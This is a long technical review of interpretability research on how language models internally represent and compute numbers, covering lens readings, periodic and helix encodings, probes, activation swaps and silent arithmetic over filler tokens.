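The best objection to the view is that some numerical work depends on the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed it, Claude did much worse on GSM8K, a set of math problems, if it had to answer directly than if it could write out its steps. The suppression removes the strongest J-lens directions regardless of what they name, so it may have removed words that describe the problem rather than the quantities. The character-counting swaps partly address this uncertainty, because they changed only numbers and the answers changed to match. Claude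 also struggles to solve a multi-step arithmetic problem silently while keeping another concept in mind, as one would expect if both use the same limited space.

The results for countries are another problem for this view. Gurnee and colleagues count one-step factual recall among the tasks a model can do without the J-space, and completing "the capital of France is" is surely a routine example. Yet swapping countries redirected such completions almost every time. Swaps can evidently affect routine tasks, so routine processing alone cannot explain why they failed for number words but worked for countries.

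The view also requires that circuits for numbers take their inputs from directions that the J-lens vectors miss. The heuristic neurons make this plausible. A model has to identify a country to find its capital, but it can add two numbers by combining their rough sizes and last digits. This reasoning applies most clearly to arithmetic and is weaker for facts about a particular number, where the model does have to identify the number.

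With that addition, the view makes testable predictions. In a routine calculation, such as wrapping a line or filling in the next value in a familiar kind of table, number tokens should be weak or absent in the lens until the answer is due. Swapping them or suppressing the J-space should have little effect. But replacing a feature that the circuit uses, such as the one for 6 + 9, should change the answer.

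In an unfamiliar calculation, the model has to pass a number to an operation it doesn't usually perform on that number. The number should then appear in the lens, and swapping it should change the result. Finding the first letter of a character count is a good example, and it was the task in which Claude's lens contained the most numbers.

A model that lacks both a suitable circuit and a way to pass the number on should fail. GPT-NeoX-20B may be an example. When Baeumel and colleagues gave it sums with three operands, such as 75 + 16 − 48, it answered at most 12 per cent correctly. In 62 per cent of the samples, the logit lens showed no more than one operand. But GPT-NeoX-20B is an old model and may have failed for other reasons.

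These predictions could be circular. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it does not need the J-space. The claim that automatic arithmetic bypasses the J-space would then be true by definition and explain nothing. They also say that they cannot predict whether an arbitrary computation will use the J-space. Researchers would need a separate measure of how practised a calculation is, such as how often similar ones occur in the training data.

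Practice often turns a deliberate skill into an automatic one in people, and a model might likewise start with nameable numbers and replace them with dedicated circuits during training. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign of such a change in published copies of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of training. The model already relied on heuristic neurons at 23,000 training steps, the earliest stage with good arithmetic. Switching off 25 of these neurons per layer for each problem reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every stage examined, up to the final one at 143,000 steps. These tests used only single-step problems, but applying the J-lens to the same copies on problems that need an intermediate result would show whether nameable numbers appear first and fade as training goes on.

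## The view that numbers are stored in a shape that word-based readers miss

Several studies suggest that the numbers a dedicated circuit receives are stored geometrically. On this view, the activation encodes the exact value as a position on a set of circles or along a scale, so different numbers have related codes. A lens gives every token its own direction and treats 7 and 8 as two separate words, so it might miss most of this structure. That would explain why probes can read numbers that the J-lens barely lists. It would also fit one of Gurnee and colleagues' explanations for the failed number-word swaps, which is that the model holds the number along directions the token vectors don't match.

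### Numbers as waves

The idea took shape in 2024 with work by Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on sums of numbers up to 260, phrased like "Put together 15 and 93", until it answered 99.7 per cent of new sums correctly. They then looked for repeating patterns in the number embeddings, the vectors that number tokens start with. If $e(n)$ is the embedding of the number $n$ and there are $N$ numbers, the Fourier transform at period $T$ is

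$$F_T = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} e(n)\,e^{-2\pi i n/T}$$

A large value means that part of the embedding repeats every $T$ numbers. GPT-2-XL had large values at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A pattern with period 2 distinguishes odd from even numbers, and one with period 10 encodes the last digit.

The model also used slower waves, which give a number's approximate size. When Zhou and colleagues removed the slow waves from the MLP layers' outputs, accuracy fell to 36 per cent and the model made errors of 10, 50 and 100. When they removed the fast waves from the attention outputs instead, accuracy fell to 78 per cent and the errors were smaller than 6. This split resembles the two pathways that Anthropic's researchers later found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for rough size and one for the last digit.

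Later work confirmed the periods in many more models. *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found that all eight shared the same 63 strongest frequencies.

But a spike is weaker evidence than researchers first thought. *Convergent Evolution* found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system it examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. A spike at period 10 means that numbers with different last digits have different *average* embeddings, but a reader may still be unable to tell individual numbers apart by their last digit.

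A one-dimensional example from the same paper shows why. Suppose the embedding of $n$ is a single value,

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod 10) + B\,\lfloor n/10 \rfloor$$

where $A$ sets the spacing between last digits and $B$ the spacing between blocks of ten. With $A = 5$ and $B = 0.03$, the numbers from 0 to 999 form ten tight clusters, one for each last digit, and a linear probe separates them almost perfectly. With $B = 31$ the blocks spread out along the line, every last digit occurs everywhere, and the best linear probe does barely better than chance. The spike at period 10 is the same size in both cases.

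Real models can fail in the same way. *Convergent Evolution* trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same 10 billion tokens. The LSTM had the larger spike at period 10, but linear probes could not read the last digit from its embeddings. The probe scored 85 on the transformer, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

Large pretrained models pass this stricter test, which supports the periodic account. In eight models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, linear probes read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. For division by 7, the probes performed at or near chance in seven of the models but scored 84 on DeepSeek-V3. The codes evidently follow the decimal system, at least in smaller models.

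### Digits on circles

A second proposal from 2024, Levy and Geva's *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from the mistakes that models make. Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B sums with several operands. About 80 per cent of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last one, such as 633 or 823 instead of 833. If the model stored a total as a point on a scale, noise should mostly push the answer to nearby values, such as 831 or 834.

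They therefore looked for a separate code for each digit. A circular probe $P$ maps the activation to a point on a circle with ten marks, like a clock with ten hours:

$$P h \approx \left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{10},\; \sin\frac{2\pi d}{10}\right)$$

where $d$ is the digit. Levy and Geva trained one probe per digit on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. They recovered every digit of a number correctly 91 per cent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B, averaged over layers from the third onwards. The two models split numbers into tokens differently, so the code doesn't seem to come from the tokenizer. Probes for digits in other bases were usually right less than 20 per cent of the time, and one circle with 2,000 marks, meant to give the whole value at once, was right less than 1 per cent of the time. The digit probes also worked to some extent on numbers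 written as words, without any training on them.

To test whether the model uses these circles, Levy and Geva reversed the activation along a probe's two directions at layer 3 while Llama 3 8B completed prompts such as "375 + 0 =". This should shift one digit by 5, turning 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. An edit along a straight number direction gave the exact result less than 1 per cent of the time. Levy and Geva suggest that most of the circle edits failed to give the exact number because the model may have other copies of it or may move some of it elsewhere before layer 3.

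### The helix

The most complete proposal combines circles with a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation at the token for a number $a$ as

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^\top$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\; \dots,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]$$

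With one circle, this is an ordinary helix. As $a$ grows, the point goes round the circle while it moves along the line. The full version uses four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, which gives nine terms in all. The matrix $C$, fitted by regression, maps those nine terms into the model's much larger activation space.

This includes much of the digit code. The circle for the last digit is the period-10 circle. The tens digit goes around its own circle once every hundred numbers, but it moves in jumps, while the position on the period-100 circle changes smoothly.

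Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching to test whether the model uses the helix, which a good fit alone would not show. They ran GPT-J on a problem with a different number in place of $a$, then replaced that number's activation with the helix's reconstruction of the activation for $a$. The table shows how much this raised the score of the answer for $a$ at the best layer. It also shows the effect of copying the whole activation, and of three alternatives: circles without the line, the activation's first nine principal components (the directions in which activations vary most), and a polynomial in $a$.

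| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a / 5$, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of $a / 2$ | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

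For addition, a helix with nine terms reproduced 86 per cent of the effect of copying the whole activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. When the helix was fitted to only 80 per cent of the numbers, it still worked on the rest. Removing the helix's directions damaged addition about as much as removing the entire activation.

The results are weaker for other tasks. Principal components beat the helix on division, multiplication and the equation. The helix reproduced only 68 per cent of the effect on the equation, even though the answer is simply $a$. The activation must therefore contain other information about the number that some tasks use and the helix leaves out. The number-word swaps tested four different functions, so even a perfect edit to the helix might not have changed all of them.

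At the last position in the prompt, GPT-J also holds a helix for the sum. MLP layers 14 to 18 build it from the helices of the two operands, and later layers turn it into scores for number tokens. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model combines the angles with trigonometric identities such as $\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$, but they could not isolate that step. The evidence for a helix of the sum was weaker in Llama3.1-8B, which may use additional methods. GPT-J also seems to represent three-digit numbers in a different space, since its main number direction has a break at 100.

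Storing numbers on circles makes answers more resistant to noise than storing them on a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's codes for the numbers from 0 to 99. The line fitted closely ($R^2 = 0.997$), but adding positions along it gave the right answer for less than 20 per cent of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80 per cent right. On a line with 100 numbers, a tiny error leads to a neighbouring number. On the period-2 circle, odd and even numbers lie on opposite sides, so a tiny error does not turn one into the other.

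### Compressed scales

A model could also represent quantity on a scale that places large numbers closer together. In psychology, Weber's law holds that the smallest difference people can notice grows in proportion to the quantity, as it would if the brain used a roughly logarithmic scale. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) applies this idea to language models. On a logarithmic scale, 7 and 8 are 0.134 apart, 70 and 71 are 0.014 apart, and 700 and 701 are 0.0014 apart.

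The distance between GPT-J's codes for $a$ and $a + \delta$ grows in proportion to $\delta$ among single digits, but more slowly than $\delta$ over the range from 0 to 99. This pattern could reflect compression, but a helix would also produce it. Points on a circle can never be further apart than its diameter, so the straight-line distance between them levels off. A better test would compare pairs with the same difference at different sizes, such as 10 and 15 against 80 and 85. On a logarithmic scale, the second pair is much closer together than the first, while on a helix both pairs are the same distance apart.

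Compression would do little to explain the failed swaps, because it leaves the most room between the smallest numbers and so would make small integers the easiest to distinguish and edit.

### From 7 to 8 in a straight line

Circular codes could cause trouble for edits that work along straight lines. On a circle of radius 1 and period $T$, the code for $n$ is

$$u_n = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\; \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

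and the cosine similarity between the codes for 7 and 8 is $\cos(2\pi/T)$. The two numbers are opposites on the period-2 circle and almost identical on the period-100 circle. Whether 8 is a close neighbour of 7 or its exact opposite therefore depends on which circle a later layer uses.

An edit that adds $u_8 - u_7$ to the code for 7 lands exactly on 8. If a researcher doubles the edit, in the hope of a clearer effect, it lands on

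$$u_7 + 2(u_8 - u_7) = 2u_8 - u_7$$

which lies outside the circle, at a distance from the centre of

$$\sqrt{5 - 4\cos(2\pi/T)}$$

For the period-10 circle, this is 1.33. The new point's angle falls between 8 and 9, about three quarters of the way to 9. The other circles give different results:

| Period | Similarity of 7 and 8 | Distance from centre after doubled step | Number at the new angle |
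|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 3.00 | Any even number |
| 5 | 0.31 | 1.94 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 1.33 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 1.00 | 9.0 |

The straight part of the helix, which encodes the number's size, would also be at 9, but the period-2 circle would mark the number as even. No number has this combination of codes. An edit that is too small causes a similar problem, because half a step puts the period-2 code at the centre of its circle, where it is neither odd nor even.

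A later layer could still decode 8 after the doubled step. Suppose it scores each number by the dot product between that number's code and the activation, with equal weight on the four circles. After the single step, 8 scores 4.00 and the next-highest number, 18, scores 3.81. After the doubled step, they score 6.88 and 6.73. The number 8 still scores highest, but its lead has shrunk from 0.19 to 0.15 even though the edit is twice as large.

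This probably did not happen in the number-word trials. Number words had the lowest workspace loadings, so their swaps were probably too small to overshoot, even at double strength.

### Probes of the right shape

If numbers have a periodic code, a probe designed for that code should read them better than a general one. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, proposed such a probe for number embeddings, and Štefánik and colleagues applied it to activations throughout the network. It gives every number $n$ a list $s_n$ of sines and cosines at many frequencies, and scores how well $n$ matches the activation $h$:

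$$f_n(h) = (W_{\text{out}}\,s_n)\cdot(W_{\text{in}}\,h)$$

Training sets the two matrices, and the probe outputs the number with the highest score. Because the sines and cosines are fixed in advance, the probe can identify numbers that never occurred in its training data. An ordinary classifier cannot do this because it has to learn separate weights for each number from examples.

Štefánik and colleagues tested six models on numbers in word problems, dates, medical codes and recipes, and kept 100 numbers out of the training data. Separate probes for each layer were more than 90 per cent accurate in most cases and more than 70 per cent accurate in all but three. The weak results came mostly from the first and last layers. For three of the models, they also trained one probe on all layers except one and tested it on the remaining layer. It was 95 to 100 per cent accurate in the middle layers,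 so the models encode numbers in much the same way through most of the network.

A probe that combines many periods can recover a number's exact value directly. This revises Levy and Geva's 2024 conclusion that probes can recover a number's digits but not its exact value. Their whole-value probe used only one circle, and 2,000 values on one circle are very close together.

The sinusoidal probe also works on results that the model has to calculate. When Llama 3.2 3B added or subtracted correctly, the probe identified the answer before the model output it, with close to 100 per cent accuracy. The probe was less reliable for multiplication and division, and much worse for all four operations when the model's answer was wrong.

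Some of those errors seem to arise late. According to the probe, the model had computed the correct result internally in 56.8 per cent of its wrong subtractions, 26.3 per cent of its wrong multiplications and 94.4 per cent of its wrong divisions. These shares may be too high, because a probe applied at every layer has many chances to find the right number. But at least some of the correct results must have been real, because when Štefánik and colleagues removed one of the three layers that most often spoiled a correct division, division errors fell by 27 to 64 per cent, depending on the layer.

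### One direction per number can be enough

The success of these probes seems to support the view that word-based readers have the wrong shape. In fact, it undermines the simplest version of that view. The sinusoidal probe's formula can be rearranged as

$$f_n(h) = \left(W_{\text{in}}^\top W_{\text{out}}\,s_n\right)\cdot h$$

The part in brackets is a fixed direction for the number $n$ that does not depend on the activation, and the probe picks the number whose direction matches the activation best. A lens ranks tokens in the same way, apart from the model's rescaling step. One direction per number is therefore enough to read a periodic code, provided that the directions follow the code.

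A circle suits this method better than a line. If the model stored a value $x$ only as a position along one direction, each token's score would be a linear function of $x$. The best available arrangement gives number $n$ the score $nx - n^2/2$. For $x = 50$ and numbers from 0 to 99, the correct number scores 1,250 and its neighbours 1,249.5, a lead of 0.04 per cent of the range of scores. With the four equal circles, the correct number leads the next-highest score by 2.7 per cent of the range.

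There is good evidence that the output vectors for number tokens share the periodic structure. When Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to the outputs of single layers in GPT-2-XL, the scores of number tokens rose and fell with periods of about 2, 5 and 10. For 15 + 93, one layer raised the scores of all even numbers, and the sum of the five strongest waves in the final scores was enough to pick out 108. GPT-J's mistakes show the same pattern. When it gets a sum wrong, its answer is exactly 10 too small in 46 per cent of cases and exactly 10 too large in 28 per cent. Numbers 10 apart share their position on the period-2, period-5 and period-10 circles, so a periodic code would make them easy to confuse.

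The J-lens list from Claude's silent character count is consistent with this, since it included *thirty* and *fifty*, both 10 away from the correct count. But round numbers are also common words, so the list is only weak evidence.

Periodic output vectors would also make swaps work. Suppose the J-lens vectors for 7 and 8 had the same shape as the model's internal codes, and the activation contained the code for 7. The activation's coordinates along the two vectors would be 1 and 0, and swapping them would give exactly the code for 8, on every circle at once. A curved code therefore doesn't prevent an edit from moving directly from one number's point to another's.

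The view can therefore explain the failed swaps only if the J-lens vectors for numbers point in the wrong directions. There are reasons to suspect they do. Štefánik and colleagues found that middle layers concentrate the number code in a few sine features, while the input and output embeddings spread it over many. They also found that probes trained on middle layers transfer poorly to the first and last layers. This mismatch should make the logit lens less accurate, and the J-lens corrects for it only with an average over ordinary text. In GPT-J, nonlinear MLP neurons turn the helix of a sum into scores for number tokens. If such neurons are inactive in most ordinary text, the average could largely omit their effect.

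Researchers could check this directly on a model with public weights by fitting one helix to the J-lens vectors for the numbers 0 to 99 and another to the activations, then measuring how well the two line up. Spikes in the J-lens vectors alone would not be enough, as the LSTM shows. If the helices matched, the shape of the code could no longer explain the failed swaps. If they didn't, the researchers could rotate the activation along its own circles from 7 to 8 and see whether the model's answers changed. If this edit succeeded where the swap had failed, that would be strong evidence that J-lens vectors miss the code the model uses.

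### Numbers that span several tokens

Long numbers cause a different problem, whatever shape they are stored in, because the J-lens has vectors only for single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues tested reading on 126 prompts and swapping on 112 pairs of intermediates, and the J-lens did worse at both as the intermediates spanned more tokens. The template lens, which extends the J-lens to words and phrases of several tokens, did not get worse. Evidently the J-lens failed because it lacked a suitable vector, and the model still held the concept in a form that a better lens could read and change.

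Models do gather information about a long number at its last token. Štefánik and colleagues replaced the numbers in recent BBC news articles with longer ones of two to six tokens, then tried to read the earlier tokens from the activation at the last token. In Llama 3.2 1B, the sinusoidal probe recovered the second-to-last token with 99 per cent accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens, or nine digits, and was close to zero for the fifth token back from the last.

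The tuned lens did far worse than the probe on the same numbers, but the comparison is not quite fair. The lens is trained to match the model's prediction of the next token, whereas these numbers are tokens that have already appeared in the text.

*Convergent Evolution* found similar results for numbers up to 999,999. In Llama-3-8B, a linear probe on the middle-layer activation at a number's last token scored 99 for the last digit and 92 for the last three digits. Llama groups digits from the left, so the last three digits do not always form their own token, and the model then has to combine information from several tokens.

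A J-lens list could contain both tokens of a two-token number and still not identify it. In Llama 3, 123456 and 456123 consist of the same two tokens in a different order, and a ranked list doesn't show that order. With a tokenizer that splits numbers into single digits, the same problem begins at 10. A swap also has to account for order, because replacing 123 with 124 changes 123456 by a thousand but 456123 by one.

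The template lens gets past the single-token limit. But numbers are an extreme case, because there are 900,000 six-digit numbers alone and many differ only slightly. A lens with a separate vector for each number would be unwieldy, whereas probes for each digit or remainder cover them all with a few directions.

None of this helps explain why the swaps of number words failed. Those words were small integers, which normally have their own tokens, so the J-lens had a vector for each of them and the model did not have to assemble them from several positions.

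## The view that numbers are readable and the failures come from the test

In the failed swaps, the number words were already in the prompt, so the model didn't need to calculate them. Numbers may be easy to read when a model has to work them out and hold them for a later step. If so, the failures came from which numbers researchers tested, where in the model they looked and what they counted as success, rather than from anything special about numbers. Most of the evidence for this view comes from calculations that models do without writing out the steps.

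### Silent arithmetic in Claude

The J-lens readings of 21, 42 and 49 on the prompt "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" come from Claude Opus 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues tracked each value's rank at the last token across the layers, which they number by depth from 0 to 100. None of the three values appeared in roughly the first third of the network. They then rose together and separated only around layer 71, where 21 reached the top of the list. 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 came first only in the final layers. Activation patching showed that the calculation depended on the same depths.

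Requiring the number to rank first is a strict test, because it has to beat every word in the vocabulary as well as every other number. The shared rise before layer 71 is much weaker evidence, because it would also occur if the model were only preparing to write some number, rather than a particular one.

Claude can calculate while it writes something else, as when *nine* and then *seven* appeared in the lens while it copied a sentence about a painting. In the larger version of that experiment, a trial succeeded if the target number ranked first at any layer and any position during the copying. With the instruction, a substantial share of trials succeeded, and the share was higher in larger models. Almost none succeeded without the instruction, so accidental hits are unlikely to explain the result, even though each trial had many chances to produce one. Even an instruction to ignore the target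 made it appear more often than no instruction did.

### Calculating over rows of dots

The most thorough case for readable numbers comes from *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of two models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion). Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks asked the models for immediate answers and inserted a row of dots, the numbers from 1 upwards, or the alphabet between the question and the answer. This filler contained no reasoning, but it gave the models extra token positions at which to calculate.

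There were four kinds of question. The first asked for a fact plus a number, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. The second asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The third asked for a letter in an unstated name, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. The fourth was a chain of equations with nonsense names. For example, if *bec* is 50 and *cad* is 2*bec* − 21, what is 2*cad* − 29? The model has to go from 50 to 100, 79, 158 and finally 129, with no facts to recall.

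Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54 to about 72 per cent on a fact plus a number, and from 31 to 61 per cent on the equations. It helped much less with two facts, where accuracy rose from 21 to 24 per cent. Filler placed before the question did not help, as one would expect if the models use it to process the question.

The attention weights are consistent with this. Without filler, the position that produces DeepSeek V3's answer put as much as 15.8 per cent of its attention on the question in layer 40. With filler, that dropped to 3 or 4 per cent, and 13 to 18 per cent went to the filler, which in turn attended to the question. When Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens to the filler positions on two-fact questions, they found one atomic number near the start of the filler, the other further along, and the sum in the late layers just before the answer.

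On the equations, the steps appeared in the order of the calculation. With no filler, they appeared in successive layers at the answer position, much as 21, 42 and 49 did in Claude. With 25 dots as filler, the same sequence was spread across the dots.

### Reading the filler without knowing the answer

To find these patterns, Brauer and colleagues had to know which numbers to look for. They also built a pipeline that needs no correct answers and no training.

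It starts by recording the activation at every layer and filler position. The logit lens then turns each activation in the second half of the network, layers 30 to 60, into a probability for every token. Some tokens are probable on every prompt simply because of the format. To remove them, the pipeline takes the probability $p_e(w)$ of token $w$ on prompt $e$ and subtracts the token's average over all $N$ prompts at the same layer and position:

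$$r_e(w) = p_e(w) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{e'=1}^{N} p_{e'}(w)$$

The pipeline keeps the 30 highest-scoring tokens at each layer and position, then adds up each token's scores across all layers and positions. A token can therefore rank high because of one strong reading or many weak ones. The pipeline gives the 50 tokens with the highest totals to a judge, either Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, which guesses the numbers or names the model was working with. The judge is not given the original question or the model's answer.

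Subtracting the average has a drawback particular to numbers. It raised Sonnet's score on two-fact questions from 73.8 to 82.4 per cent when the filler was ten dots. But when the filler was a row of numbers, it also removed numbers the model needed, and the share of prompts on which Haiku had both atomic numbers among its first ten guesses fell from 90.6 to 79.1 per cent.

The table gives the results for questions that the models answered correctly. Without a judge, a number had to be one of the two highest-ranked *number* tokens, and a name had to match one of the two highest-ranked word tokens. With a judge, the target had to be among the judge's first two guesses.

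| Question | Model | Target | No judge (%) | Haiku (%) | Sonnet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | The fact | 84.8 | 89.3 | 94.3 |
| Two facts | DeepSeek V3 | Both facts | 35.2 | 51.1 | 82.3 |
| Two facts | Kimi K2 | Both facts | 74.1 | 75.7 | 90.0 |
| Letter in a name | DeepSeek V3 | The name | 66.9 | 85.9 | 92.7 |
| Letter in a name | Kimi K2 | The name | 62.4 | 83.9 | 90.2 |
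| Equations | DeepSeek V3 | The middle value (79 in the example) | 82.1 | 82.6 | 82.6 |

In DeepSeek V3, a single number was at least as easy to read as a name. The comparison is inexact, because numbers competed only with other numbers, while a name could be matched by a fragment or its Chinese translation, but it gives no sign that numbers are harder to read. Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in writing, gave a similar result. With its written reasoning suppressed, the two atomic numbers ranked first and second in 80.6 per cent of two-fact questions.

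The score of 35.2 per cent is low partly because the test required both atomic numbers to be in the top two, so a reading failed if any other number took either place. That other number was often the sum. With 25 dots, one of the two atomic numbers was in the top two in 80 per cent of cases and the other in only 48 per cent. The less frequent one had a median rank of 3 when it appeared in the list.

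The effect of this competition is clear in the wrong answers. On two-fact questions with ten dots, DeepSeek V3's score was 34 per cent when it answered correctly and 55 per cent when it answered wrongly. The sum was in the top two in 21.7 per cent of the correct cases but only 2.0 per cent of the wrong ones, which left more of those places for the atomic numbers. The lens also showed that when the model answered wrongly, it had usually recalled both facts but failed to add them.

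### How much the judge contributes

A capable judge might guess the numbers instead of finding them in the list. To check this, Brauer and colleagues gave the judge the list from a different prompt. Its accuracy fell to about 1 per cent, so it must rely on something in the right list.

Two further controls on the two-fact questions changed what Sonnet saw. When it saw only the number tokens, its score fell from 82.3 to 36.4 per cent for DeepSeek V3 and from 90.0 to 73.1 per cent for Kimi K2, about the same as with no judge. When it saw the full list with the two correct numbers replaced by random ones, it scored 39.2 per cent for DeepSeek V3 and 28.2 per cent for Kimi K2.

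The judge can give numbers that are not in the list, although Brauer and colleagues conclude that it only selects from those that are. In 39 per cent of the DeepSeek V3 cases, Sonnet named both atomic numbers after they had been removed from the list, presumably because it could identify the elements and supply their numbers. In one of the published lists, the Chinese word for boron ranks first and *Neptune* second, ahead of 93 and 5, the atomic numbers of neptunium and boron. Part of the 82 per cent therefore comes from readable words and the judge's knowledge of chemistry.

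The equations contain no such clues, and the judge added almost nothing on them. The 82 per cent for equations is the best single measure of how readable a calculated number is.

### A second lens gives the same readings

The previous view requires the J-lens vectors for numbers to point in the wrong directions. Brauer and colleagues provide some evidence against this. They fitted a J-lens to DeepSeek V3 and compared it with the logit lens on 244 two-fact questions that the model answered correctly, counting how often the right value came first among whole-number tokens. At the best layer and position, which were the same for both lenses in every comparison, the logit lens found one atomic number in 78.7 per cent of cases and the J-lens in 77.5 per cent. The figures were 57.8 and 59.8 per cent for the other atomic number, and 88.5 and 88.1 per cent for the sum.

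These readings come from layers 50, 51 and 59 of a network with about 60 layers. The two lenses grow more alike towards the end of a network, so their agreement here is weaker evidence about the middle layers. But at these depths, at least, the directions of the J-lens vectors for numbers are good enough for reading.

The comparison ranked only whole numbers because, in the first two thirds of DeepSeek V3, this J-lens raises the scores of all number tokens together. A researcher who counted any number in the list as a sign of calculation would find many but would not learn which number the model had worked out.

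### Transplanting the filler

Brauer and colleagues also tested whether the models use what the filler positions contain. At each attention layer, a model stores two vectors for every token, a key and a value, in the KV cache. The keys determine how much later tokens attend to each earlier token, and the values carry the information they take in. The researchers replaced the cache entries at the filler positions with the corresponding entries from another prompt, the donor, and checked whether the model's output shifted towards the donor's answer.

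The test of adding a number to a fact used 500 pairs of prompts, with each pair adding the same number to two different facts. With 100 dots, the transplant moved the donor's answer from rank 96 to rank 11 among the possible next tokens. The model gave that answer in 13 per cent of all cases, and in 22 per cent of those where it had answered the donor question correctly and the original question wrongly.

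The equation test used 409 pairs of prompts with the same arithmetic but a different middle value. The transplant raised the donor's answer from rank 236 to rank 15. It changed the model's answer in 34.7 per cent of cases but produced the donor's answer in only 6.4 per cent, so most of the changed answers matched neither prompt.

In the two-fact questions, the lens also showed which filler positions mattered. The donor and the original prompt shared one element and differed in the other. Transplanting all 53 filler positions raised the donor's answer by 70 places. Transplanting only the 12 positions where the lens most often found the differing number raised it by 65, while transplanting the other 41 raised it by only 12.

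These results show that the filler holds information specific to each question and that the model uses it. But the transplant copies everything at those positions, so the results don't establish that the model uses the direction a lens reads. In the pairs that added the same number, the filler could have carried the finished sum instead of the fact. Full swaps may be rare because the model can still attend to the original question, which the transplant leaves in place.

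### Weaker readings in smaller models

Other studies of silent arithmetic have found intermediate results less reliably. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.2-3B on expressions with three operands from 1 to 9, such as "2 + 3 * 3 =". The model answered 4,401 of 8,547 prompts correctly. On those prompts, the researchers used the logit lens to look for the intermediate result (9 in the example above) as a numeral or a word.

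The test found the intermediate result at layers 16 to 27 for 2,799 prompts, or 63.6 per cent. It is unclear how strict the test was, because the described method counts an intermediate that is among the top ten tokens, but the reported figure is the number of prompts for which it ranked first. Small operands can also produce false positives. In "1 * 7 + 2", the intermediate is 7, which is already in the prompt, so a copied operand would look like a calculated product.

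Their probe has a similar weakness. It predicted the intermediate well from activations immediately after the first layer, long before the intermediate appeared in the logit lens. But if an activation contains 3 and 4, a linear probe can get 7 by adding them itself, even if the model hasn't. The timing in the logit lens is better evidence that the model does the calculation, because the intermediate always reached first place after an MLP block rather than directly after attention. That fits the earlier finding that MLP layers produce the results of arithmetic.

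Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also switched off attention one layer at a time. When they did this in the first layer, the model got 95.7 per cent of the answers wrong, compared with 42.2 per cent for the next layer. This test is blunt because removing attention cuts off everything a layer brings in from other positions. In a more selective edit, they swapped some entries between the activations for the plus and multiplication signs, and in several examples the model then calculated in the wrong order. They had chosen those entries for their effect on the wrong answer, so a few successes are unsurprising. The edit also changed only the order of operations, not any of the numbers.

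The most negative result concerns Huginn-3.5B, a model that runs four of its blocks repeatedly before it answers. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran those blocks 16 times on questions like "What is (9 + 8) * 2?" They read the activation after each block with the logit lens and with the coda lens, which first passes the activation through the model's two final blocks.

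The two lenses gave almost opposite results. With the logit lens, many of the top five tokens were numbers after the first three repeated blocks, but almost none were after the fourth. With the coda lens, almost none were numbers after the first two blocks, but nearly all were after the fourth. In one example, the same activation gave *inc*, *unity* and *friendships* with the logit lens and 6, 5 and 1 with the coda lens. A researcher using only one of these lenses could have concluded that the number had disappeared.

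Even with the better lens for each block, Lu and colleagues found no clear sequence of steps. They selected 67 correctly answered questions in which the intermediate result and the answer were different single digits, as in 2 * 3 + 1, where 6 should appear before 7. Instead, both rose quickly in the early steps, with the answer ahead. In most examples the intermediate result overtook the answer around the sixth repetition. This might mean the model was revising its answer, but they did not test this.

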